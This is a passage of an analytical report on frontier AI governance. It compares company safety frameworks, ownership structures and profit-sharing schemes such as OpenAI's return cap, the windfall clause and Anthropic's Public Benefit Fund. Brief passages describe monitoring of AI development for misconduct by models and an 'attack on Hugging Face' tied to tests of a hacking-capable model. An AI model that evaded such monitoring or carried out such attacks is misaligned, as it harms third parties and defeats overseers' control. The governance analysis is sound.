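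| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Outside reviews of risk reports; logs of all critical AI development work | A promise to pause alone became a promise to consider it, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | The newer document counts smaller disasters as severe | Requirements can change if rivals have weaker ones |
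| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Covers manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company | Earlier commitments to pause no longer have any real effect |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Covers loss of control; fuller descriptions of how disasters could happen | Weaker commitment to pause |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | First final version | Specific capability limits in the draft disappeared |

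Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some promise to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and all four weakened or abandoned it. Anthropic is under a trust, OpenAI under a nonprofit, Google DeepMind under a parent company and Meta under its founder. If trusts and nonprofits protect expensive safety promises better than other owners do, Anthropic and OpenAI should have kept theirs better than Google DeepMind and Meta did.

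The most likely explanation is that all four feared the same rivals. Several now tie their own caution to what competitors do, and the Institute's reviewers think this encourages all companies to lower their standards together. All five companies in the table also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in California and the European Union approached. Competition and law seem to have moved these companies in similar directions regardless of who owned them. Ownership may still affect how far each company moves, since Anthropic and OpenAI kept the most detailed frameworks.

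#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3 in February 2026. One of the Institute's reviewers said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which is plausible because other companies had treated the policy as a model. The 34% in the first table is for version 2.2.

The new version is weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Anthropic promised that, as its models approach the ability to automate important research, it will log all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and misconduct, by staff as well as by models. However, some of the toughest controls appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, including enforcing the rules on internal use against everyone "up to and including the CEO". There is no public account of what Anthropic's trustees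 thought of these changes.

#### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. When it published the framework, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law requires.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document watered-down. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, whereas under the newer document OpenAI merely "may solicit and obtain input". The framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly covers released models. The framework also requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research, and the newer document has no equivalent requirement.

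These gaps matter because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, and OpenAI has named the newer document as that framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the older document would mainly damage OpenAI's reputation. A company with a strict voluntary policy and a milder, legally enforceable one can later drop the strict parts with little consequence.

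But the coalition leaves out that the newer document sets a lower threshold for harm, which counts in OpenAI's favour. The Preparedness Framework treats harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Californian law does. The newer document also requires OpenAI to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days and to present the change to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Neither document describes the committee's power to halt a release.

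OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 showed that a company's conduct can be only loosely connected to its safety documents. The company had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, but had not done so when Astra's hacking abilities helped to prompt the pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. If the monitoring raises its most serious alert and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was its first model at the critical level.

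OpenAI acted more carefully that month than its outdated written policy alone would have led a reader to expect. Companies can also act less carefully than their policies suggest. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without reporting its test results, though it had committed to share them. A high framework score is a reason to expect careful conduct, but it doesn't prove that a company acted carefully.

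### Why these comparisons can't settle the cause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, set up a company with an unusual structure and wrote one of the first safety frameworks. Their concern about AI could have led them to do both. If so, imposing Anthropic's structure on Meta would do little to change Meta's grade. A comparison of nine companies, only two of them with unusual structures, cannot separate the effect of a structure from the effect of the people who chose it.

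The companies also differ in country, wealth and openness. The three Chinese developers and Mistral had published no framework of their own. If the five American developers were ranked at random, the two with unusual structures would take the top two places one time in ten. The Institute also relies on what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good practices could get a worse grade than an open one with poor practices.

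The grades are also partly circular, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore earn credit for the structure whose effect is in question. Leaving out the letter grades for governance does not change the ranking. The averages for the other five areas are about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. However, the experts knew which company they were grading, so they may have given a company with a trust the benefit of the doubt in the other five areas too.

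Following one company through a change of ownership is a better test, because many of its people and habits stay the same. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) rose by 0.18, from 2.10 in July 2025 to 2.28 a year later. The scores of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose structures changed much less in that time, also rose by an average of 0.18. On this crude comparison, the restructuring made no difference to OpenAI's score.

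That result deserves little weight. The Institute changed some of its indicators and reviewers between the editions, and it stopped collecting evidence before the attack on Hugging Face. Most of what the nonprofit lost in the restructuring was authority over future artificial general intelligence, which a grade for present conduct would not measure.

xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the same year, during which SpaceX bought it. But Elon Musk controlled it throughout, so a change of control can't explain the fall. The experts criticised it for weak testing and for reports that people had used its models to make sexual images of children, and it didn't answer the survey. A founder's company can evidently become much worse, by the graders' standards, with the same founder in charge.

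Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may eventually provide another comparison. The current grades are too old to help, and the experts received an even older description of Anthropic's trust.

### Nursing homes, foundations and plywood mills

Other industries have thousands of companies, and their accidents are common enough to count.

The most alarming result comes from American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), by Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta, examines what happened when private equity firms bought them. These firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. The data covered about 18,000 homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms had bought.

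The homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients, so comparing death rates directly would have been misleading. The economists instead relied on the fact that people tend to choose a home near where they live, which made some patients more likely to enter a private equity home simply because one was close by. Among short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, going to such a home raised deaths by about 11%. If 150 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, roughly 16 more would die. The homes also cut nursing staff and complied less well with care standards.

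This study is much stronger evidence of cause than any grade for an AI developer. It supports the claim that owners with a strong motive to raise profits can make a service more dangerous, at least when customers find its quality hard to judge, as customers of AI companies often do. But most American nursing homes are for-profit, so the study mainly compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with others and doesn't show that a nonprofit or a trust would have saved the patients. No frontier developer is owned by a firm that loads it with debt and plans to sell it within a few years.

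But private equity has also improved safety. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw, 2021) found that after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies, injury rates at those companies' American workplaces fell substantially and stayed lower. The fall was larger at companies that had probably been under more pressure to produce short-term profits.

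The two studies may have reached different results because employers pay for more of the harm than nursing homes do. An employer bears much of the cost of a worker's injury, through insurance, lost time and staff turnover, so an owner trying to raise profits has a reason to prevent injuries. A nursing home loses much less from a patient's avoidable death. A disaster caused by an AI model would be more like the nursing home case, since most of the damage would fall on outsiders. The injury study also gives a reason to watch Anthropic and SpaceX now that they are listed, though high-vote shares protect their leaders from some of the market pressure described in the study.

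Foundation-owned companies are the closest match to OpenAI. They are common in Denmark, where a foundation with no owners of its own can control a large business such as Novo Nordisk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn found that Danish companies under foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish companies. Earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as those with ordinary investors.

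So a business can do well for decades under people who don't personally profit from it. But the researchers measured survival and profit, not harm to the public. Survival could even be a bad sign, because a foundation may protect a company that ought to shrink. Founders also tend to give healthy companies to foundations, so foundation-owned companies would look better even if the ownership had no effect.

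A second Danish study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), bears more directly on OpenAI. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that they performed better when the foundation was more clearly separate from the company's managers. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also run the company it oversees. Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance, but separation should help at least as much with safety, since people rarely catch their own mistakes.

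Evidence on employee ownership is thinner and older. In *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety* (1996), Leon Grunberg, Sarah Moore and Edward Greenberg compared worker-owned and conventional plywood mills in the American Northwest. They did not find that the worker-owned mills were safer, even though the owners risked injury themselves. The comparison involved few mills, and owners may report injuries more readily than employees who fear for their jobs. Still, if ownership doesn't reliably lead mill workers to protect themselves, there is little reason to assume that it leads engineers at AI companies to protect other people.

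### Publishing who can say no

Studies like the one of nursing homes are possible because the US government records what happens to each patient. Nobody keeps comparable public records of safety decisions at AI companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers start publishing such records. It asks any developer who inside the company can stop the training or release of a model, and who answers for allowing it. It also asks who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check.

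They would accept an answer only if it contains four things:

- a named person who owns the decision
- the date when the arrangement took effect
- a number that somebody else can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that the company has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that it has done neither

What the public knows about the SSC's two requested delays falls well short of this standard.

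For each important decision, the company would record beforehand who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. It would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read everything, while the public would get a summary without the challengers' names, so that a junior engineer could object safely. The proposal includes decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents to treat as minor. A record of releases alone would not have included the decision to continue the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

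Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, which they warn against treating as a score. A manager could still inflate the number of changed decisions by arranging easy challenges and accepting them all.

Such records would let a researcher compare hundreds of decisions instead of nine companies. Suppose that Larkspur AI, the invented company whose founder has the deciding votes, records 100 challenged decisions, half of which would cost little to change and half a lot. Larkspur changes 20 of the 50 low-cost decisions but only 5 of the 50 high-cost ones. A rival, where a committee without shares has the final say, also changes 20 of its 50 low-cost decisions, but 18 of its 50 high-cost ones. Because the two companies change low-cost decisions equally often, a generally more careful culture at the rival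 wouldn't explain the difference, but the committee's lack of a financial stake might.

The rival's founders might also care more about safety precisely when the stakes are high, and a hundred decisions at one company are still decisions by the same few people. Comparisons within a company over time would help. A researcher could compare decisions at Anthropic before and after spring 2027, when many employees can sell most of their shares, and decisions at OpenAI before and after a listing. If expensive challenges succeeded less often just before staff could sell, and more often afterwards, the founders' character would be unlikely to explain the change.

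The proposed records don't include how much a developer would lose by delaying, which this test needs. The developer could write down an estimate before each decision and show it to the supervisor, who could publish only whether the loss was small or large. Estimates made afterwards would be much less useful, because executives who had refused to wait would have a reason to exaggerate what they would have lost by waiting.

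## Limits on investors' returns and shares set aside for the public

By default, an AI company's profits belong to its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised some of their profits to the public. OpenAI first limited what investors could earn and later gave its Foundation a large block of shares. Anthropic has put shares into a fund, and its founders have pledged most of their own. The value of such a promise depends on who controls the money, whether anyone can enforce the promise, and whose stake shrinks as a result. These promises may also affect safety, because a charity that owns an AI company's shares loses money when caution lowers the share price.

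### OpenAI's cap on returns

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected to offer later investors a lower multiple.

Suppose an early investor paid $10 million for a claim on 1% of the profits, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $50 billion in total, the investor would receive $500 million and the cap would make no difference. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, 1% would be $10 billion, so the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $9 billion. In general, if the company pays out *P*, someone who invested *I* for a fraction *s* of the profits, with a cap of *m* times the investment, receives the smaller of *sP* and *mI*.

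A cap can also make investors more cautious. For example, a careful plan might be certain to return 80 times their money, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning 300 times or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 150 times on average and looks better. With a cap of 100 times, it returns only 50 times on average, so investors should prefer the careful plan. But this works only if they think the cap is within reach, and an investor who hopes for five times their money will behave as if there were no cap.

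The cap was binding because it was part of OpenAI's contracts with investors, but the parties could agree to change it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times within ten years. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap and gave everyone with a stake ordinary shares.

Removing the caps helped the nonprofit in most scenarios and hurt it in the most extreme ones. The caps' combined total is not public, so the table uses an assumed total of $2 trillion. The table leaves out the small ordinary stake the nonprofit held under the old system and any later change in the Foundation's 26% stake.

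| Total that OpenAI's owners eventually receive | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Almost nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $48 trillion | $13 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, so the exchange looks good for the Foundation so far. Not For Private Gain counts the nonprofit's ability to start spending sooner as a benefit of the restructuring. But the cap was meant for a future in which AI does much of the world's paid work and a single company collects the proceeds. In that future, investors would keep trillions of dollars that the nonprofit would have received under the cap.

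The Foundation could recover some of this through its warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion. On the table's assumptions, if OpenAI is worth between $2.7 trillion and $5 trillion, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant and do worse than it would have under the cap. Above $5 trillion, the result depends on how many shares the warrant provides, which OpenAI has not published. To match the old arrangement at $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 80%, which investors seem unlikely to accept.

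### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is an advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The clause is based on a company's annual profit relative to world output, whereas OpenAI's cap was based on an investor's return relative to the original investment. The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly the present level.

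| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

If Larkspur AI, the invented company, made a profit of $3 trillion in one year, it would give away nothing from the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the last $1,800 billion ($360 billion). The total would be about $371 billion, or about 12% of its profit. Alphabet, which earned roughly $130 billion in 2025, would have owed about $100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing at present.

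The clause doesn't shrink anyone's percentage of the company, and all shareholders pay in proportion to what they own. The proposal doesn't specify who would hand out the money. The company could choose the recipients itself, or it could sign the promise with an independent charity, which would then have a right to sue.

#### Enforcing the promise

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US company law allows directors to make such a promise. Enforcing it would be harder, because profit is easy to move. Larkspur could split into three companies with the same shareholders, each earning $1 trillion. Each would give away 1% of $880 billion, so together they would pay about $26 billion instead of $371 billion. A well-drafted contract would count related companies together, but Larkspur could still sell its best model cheaply to a new company that hadn't signed the contract, or pay much of the profit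 to its staff as bonuses.

The promise also falls due when the company is hardest to sue. A company with profits of $3 trillion would earn more than most countries produce, and it could afford to fight a charity in court for decades or lobby for a law cancelling the contract. OpenAI removed its cap long before any investor had publicly reported reaching it, which suggests that promises about distant profits are also vulnerable while a company is still small.

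#### Competing with companies that haven't signed

Investors may prefer a rival that will keep all its profits to a company that signs a windfall clause. The usual reply is less persuasive now than it was in 2020. It holds that signing costs almost nothing, since a windfall is unlikely, and that the company gets goodwill immediately. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. The company had an operating loss in the quarter before, so investors must have been counting on much larger profits in future. If half of the $1.5 trillion came from scenarios in which a windfall clause would take 12%, signing one would reduce the company's value by 6%, or about $90 billion.

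No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. If they all signed together, none would be at a disadvantage. But that would probably require a law, and a government able to pass one could tax very large profits instead. The idea might be more useful in an international agreement, since one country's tax does nothing for people elsewhere.

The clause would probably do little for safety, because Larkspur would still keep 88% of its $3 trillion and its executives would have nearly as much reason to reach that sum before their rivals. The case for it rests on who gains if the technology works.

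### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

Giving a charity shares in advance avoids some of these difficulties. The charity already owns the shares, it doesn't need to measure the company's profits, and the company can't pay other shareholders a dividend without also paying the charity. Not For Private Gain values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

That is less than 26% of $852 billion (about $222 billion). New shares that OpenAI has issued since October 2025 probably explain most of the difference. They dilute the Foundation's stake just as they dilute other shareholders' stakes, so the initial 26% was not a guaranteed minimum. If OpenAI sells more shares to pay for computing, the percentage will fall again unless the warrant makes up for it.

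The Foundation's board controls the money, and nine of its eleven directors also run the business. But the board can't let OpenAI take the shares back as if they were its own, because they are a charity's assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act against directors who misuse them. This makes the Foundation's stake much more secure than a promise a company has made to itself.

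#### Spending it

Shares set aside for the public help people only when someone spends the money. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, far more than the $41 million it awarded in 2025 but only about 0.5% of its wealth. A US private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be $10 billion here. OpenAI also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Spending that much would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

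Not For Private Gain argues that the pace of grantmaking is odd for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI so soon. Sam Altman recently said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI. If he is right, grants to help workers or prepare for engineered diseases will do much more good if they are made now than in the 2040s.

The Foundation has reasonable excuses for a slow start. It had hardly any staff before March, and anyone who has to give away billions quickly will probably waste some of it. It has since made some strong appointments, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science funder, to lead its work on diseases. Shares in a private company are also harder to sell than publicly traded ones, though OpenAI's staff have sold billions of dollars of theirs.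 There is no public explanation of whether the Foundation could have sold alongside them.

The Foundation can also spend money in ways that mostly help OpenAI's other shareholders. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, but they appear to have paid from their businesses. If the Foundation pays $100 million for something that OpenAI's business would otherwise have funded, its spending achieves little extra, and the business saves $100 million, about three quarters of which belongs to other shareholders.

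### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026, a month before it listed. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and it gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder action. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), from a website built with Anthropic's Claude, compares this announcement with the prospectus Anthropic filed eight days later.

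Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 Class N shares to the fund. These shares have full economic rights but almost no voting power. They made up 5% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares on June 30 and were worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83. Anthropic sold new shares in November, which slightly reduced the fund's percentage.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The Associated Press describes it as "a new entity within the company" in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic therefore still owns these shares through its subsidiary, and they don't count as outstanding for accounting purposes. The dilution will affect other shareholders only when the fund gives shares away, or sells them and gives away the cash.

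Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides where the money goes and may transfer, donate or sell the shares. No outsider appears to have a right to make it give anything away, and no attorney general supervises the fund as a charity. Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could combine different kinds of giving. This flexibility is useful because a charity can't easily put money into every kind of project, but it would also let a future board support projects that mainly benefit Anthropic.

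The announcement and the prospectus also differ on two smaller points that need explaining. The announcement makes the contribution subject to stockholder approval, while the prospectus describes it as complete and doesn't mention a vote. The announcement also rules out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations, but the prospectus doesn't repeat that promise. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. Giving independent trustees a legal right to the shares would resolve most of these doubts.

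#### How large the fund could become

The fund can receive more shares as Anthropic's value rises. According to the announcement, it can receive an extra 2% for every 50% increase "above a set baseline". This wording has two possible meanings, which lead to very different results.

If each step is half of the original price, the milestones come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times that price, and so on. A tenfold rise would pass 18 milestones, and adding 2 percentage points at each would take the fund from 5% to 41% of the company. If the steps compound, each milestone is 50% above the one before it, so a tenfold rise would pass only five and the fund would reach 15%.

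The prospectus supports the second meaning because it measures each rise from "the prior share price milestone", starting from the listing price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) therefore puts the first milestone near $124.50.

Both totals are slightly too high, because issuing new shares also increases the total number of shares. If the fund receives new shares equal to the full 2% of the existing total at each step, its share after *n* steps is 1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ. This assumes that the fund sells no shares and that Anthropic issues no others.

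| Multiple of the listing price | Share price | Fund's largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83.00 | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | $124.50 | 6.9% |
| 2.25 | $186.75 | 8.7% |
| 3.38 | $280.13 | 10.5% |
| 5.06 | $420.19 | 12.2% |
| 7.59 | $630.28 | 14.0% |

The sixth milestone is at 11.4 times the listing price, so after a tenfold rise the fund could own at most about 14% of Anthropic. The other reading would have given it about 34%. At ten times the listing price, 14% would be worth more than $2 trillion. An investor who started with 1% of the company would then own about 0.91%, but each share would be worth ten times as much, so the investor is unlikely to object to the smaller percentage.

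The board doesn't have to contribute shares at any of these milestones. It can do so only if the price has closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and the average price over the ten days before Anthropic issues the shares is also above it. These conditions prevent a contribution based on a brief jump in the price. Anthropic's shares fell below the listing price within days of their first trade, so the first milestone may take some time to reach.

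Anthropic compares the arrangement to the escalating equity awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. The comparison is apt because such awards are meant to make executives want a higher share price, and directors who care about the fund's work could come to want one too.

### What makes up Anthropic's 20%

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares "will be dedicated to the public good". The fund accounts for a quarter of this. The rest comes from the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, and from a programme in which Anthropic adds to the shares that employees pledge. Anthropic has given no breakdown, but a rough one can be estimated from other figures.

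Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts the seven founders' combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, so their 80% pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees' pledged shares are worth $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion. The percentages below are based on the roughly 16.9 billion fully diluted shares on June 30.

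| Part | Shares | Percentage of Anthropic | Who gives up the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | All shareholders, once the shares leave the fund |
| Founders' pledges | 1,352 million | 8.0% | The founders |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | 1.4% | The employees |
| Anthropic's match | About 560 million | 3.3% | All shareholders |
| Total | About 3.0 billion | 17.7% | |

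So the claim is roughly right, though slightly overstated. TechCrunch's estimate may be too low, or Anthropic may have included shares that employees had already given away. A more serious problem is that "dedicated" covers promises of very different strength.

The founders' pledges are the largest and least secure part of the total. Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have no legal force. Without them, the total falls to just under 10%, half of which is in a subsidiary that Anthropic controls. The founders may be sincere, and at least some of them were interested in giving money away long before they had any. But a founder could change their mind, divorce or die before donating, and nobody could require them or their heirs to pay. The founders could remove most of this doubt by moving the shares into irrevocable charitable trusts once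 they are free to transfer them.

The employee programme has a longer record. About half of Anthropic's staff take part. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. Weinberg pointed out before the listing, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, that this is expensive for other shareholders. The match cost $541 million in 2025, or about 4% of Anthropic's operating expenses, according to Token Runner. Because Anthropic pays in shares, the match doesn't reduce its cash, but it dilutes shareholders who aren't giving.

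#### When charities might receive it

The total value changes by billions of dollars from day to day. TechCrunch estimated that everything except the founders' pledges was worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Canelakes puts the value a few days later at $144 billion, at $87.64 a share. Even the lower figure is nearly a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025.

Charities will have to wait for most of the money. Many employees must wait until spring 2027, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year after the listing, though they can transfer some shares after about six months. Some donors will then use donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gives up the money and takes the tax deduction immediately but recommends grants later. These accounts have no minimum annual payout, so money can stay in them for years. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable.

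The amounts could still change whole fields. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, according to an Associated Press report on the listing. Nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are already trying to attract some of it. Many AI safety groups will presumably ask for money too, and a group hoping for a large grant from Anthropic's founders or the OpenAI Foundation has a reason to soften its criticism of those companies.

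### A 5% stake for the US government

OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. The proposal is not yet binding. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation, its 5% would be worth about $43 billion. Elected officials would control the money, which gives the plan a kind of legitimacy that a board of wealthy directors can't offer. But the money would go to one country's government, and who received it from there would depend on who held office.

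OpenAI hasn't said where its 5% would come from, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI issued new shares, every shareholder's stake would shrink by the same proportion. The Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%, costing it about $11 billion. If the Foundation handed over its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 21%, and it would lose the full $43 billion that the 5% is worth, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing. The coalition says this second option would also give OpenAI an advantage over rivals whose investors had to pay for their companies' contributions.

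Using the Foundation's shares would also give the public assets that the Foundation already holds for humanity's benefit. California's attorney general would have grounds to object, because the 2025 agreement requires the Foundation to hold its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that it won't take the stake from the nonprofit.

The US government already taxes these companies' profits at 21%. If it also owned shares, it could benefit from increases in their value, which can continue for years before a company reports any taxable profit, and it could sell them. In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip company Intel.

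Government shareholding creates a conflict of interest because the government also regulates AI and buys it. Officials who delayed a risky model would reduce the value of the government's own shares. If the government held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the Treasury $5 billion, a tiny amount in a federal budget of around $7 trillion. The money alone probably wouldn't sway a regulator, but political pride in a rising investment might, and so might the wish to favor companies the government partly owned. Giving the shares to an independent public fund, with no voting rights and no role in regulation, would reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it.

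### Whether a rich charity will slow the company

The people who most need to be able to slow OpenAI down work for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with nearly all its wealth in OpenAI shares. If holding back a model reduced the company's value by $2 billion, the Foundation would lose about $500 million. That is half of its planned spending for the year but only 0.25% of its wealth, so its directors should be able to accept the loss easily. A long halt that halved OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $100 billion, four times its initial commitment to health and AI resilience.

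A selfless director, like a founder who has pledged shares, could find such a loss harder to accept than a selfish one would. The best malaria charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so $500 million might in principle save 100,000 people. A director could reasonably compare that with another six months of testing, which would save as many lives on average if it removed a 1% chance of a disaster that killed 10 million people. But the patients are easier to picture than a possible disaster, so the comparison will tend to favour releasing the model. OpenAI's rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission may not prevent this, since the charitable grants serve the mission too.

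US states have faced a similar conflict over tobacco. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states billions of dollars a year, in amounts that depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay smokers about $10 billion and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and many of their attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry, urged the court to reduce the bond. The payments gave states a reason to protect a company from sudden ruin, but states have still restricted smoking gradually by raising cigarette taxes and banning it in public places.

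If charities behave the same way, the OpenAI Foundation will accept short delays but hesitate over a halt that threatens the company's survival. The two delays its safety committee requested are consistent with this, but a committee without that hesitation might also have requested only those delays if nothing worse had come up.

Rewards that arrive at a particular share price can make the problem worse. Anthropic's first milestone could bring its fund about 360 million new shares, worth $45 billion at $124.50. If the price had stayed above that level for 80 trading days, a board that cared about the fund would have an extra reason to delay bad news for another two weeks. The fund could still reach the milestone later, so it would receive the shares late rather than lose them permanently. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant has a time limit, which could make its directors more anxious as the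 deadline approaches. Contributions that grew smoothly with the price would avoid these jumps.

The old return cap had a similar flaw. It gave investors less reason to gamble on an enormous outcome but gave the nonprofit more, because every extra dollar above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit, compared with about a quarter of each dollar now.

Anthropic has partly separated financial interests from control. Its fund has almost no vote, and the trustees who elect most of its directors have no stake in the company. But those directors currently control the fund too. If Anthropic gave the fund its own trustees, the same people would no longer decide both whether to delay a model and how to spend the proceeds.

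The simplest remedy at OpenAI would be for the Foundation to sell shares. Its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. If it sold half and bought a broad mix of other investments, a delay would cost it half as much, and its grants would no longer depend on one company alone. It couldn't sell $100 billion of shares quickly without lowering the price, but it could start when the company goes public and continue for years.

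However, selling shares would leave the public owning less of OpenAI if the company came to earn a large part of the world's income. The return cap was designed for that future, in which people who had lost their wages would most need a share of the profits. The Foundation could keep the warrant for that case and sell ordinary shares to pay for grants now. Its directors would still have something to gain from an enormous rise in the share price, but much less to lose from an ordinary delay.

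## Payment for training data

Frontier developers train their models on writing, images, code and recordings by many millions of people, most of whom never agreed to it. A few have a strong legal claim to payment. For example, authors whose books Anthropic pirated could sue, and the first payments to them fell due in November 2026. Most people have a weak claim or none, so economists and campaigners have proposed ways to pay those who couldn't win in court.

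### What each supplier can demand

| Supplier | What they can demand now |
|---|---|
| Authors, musicians and artists | Damages for unlawful copying, often shared with a publisher |
| Publishers | Damages, or a fee for a licence |
| Website owners | Payment for access, if they can block the software that collects their pages |
| Annotators, who label data and rate models' answers | The agreed pay for their work |
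| Users of websites and chatbots | Deletion or an end to the use, under some laws, but rarely money |

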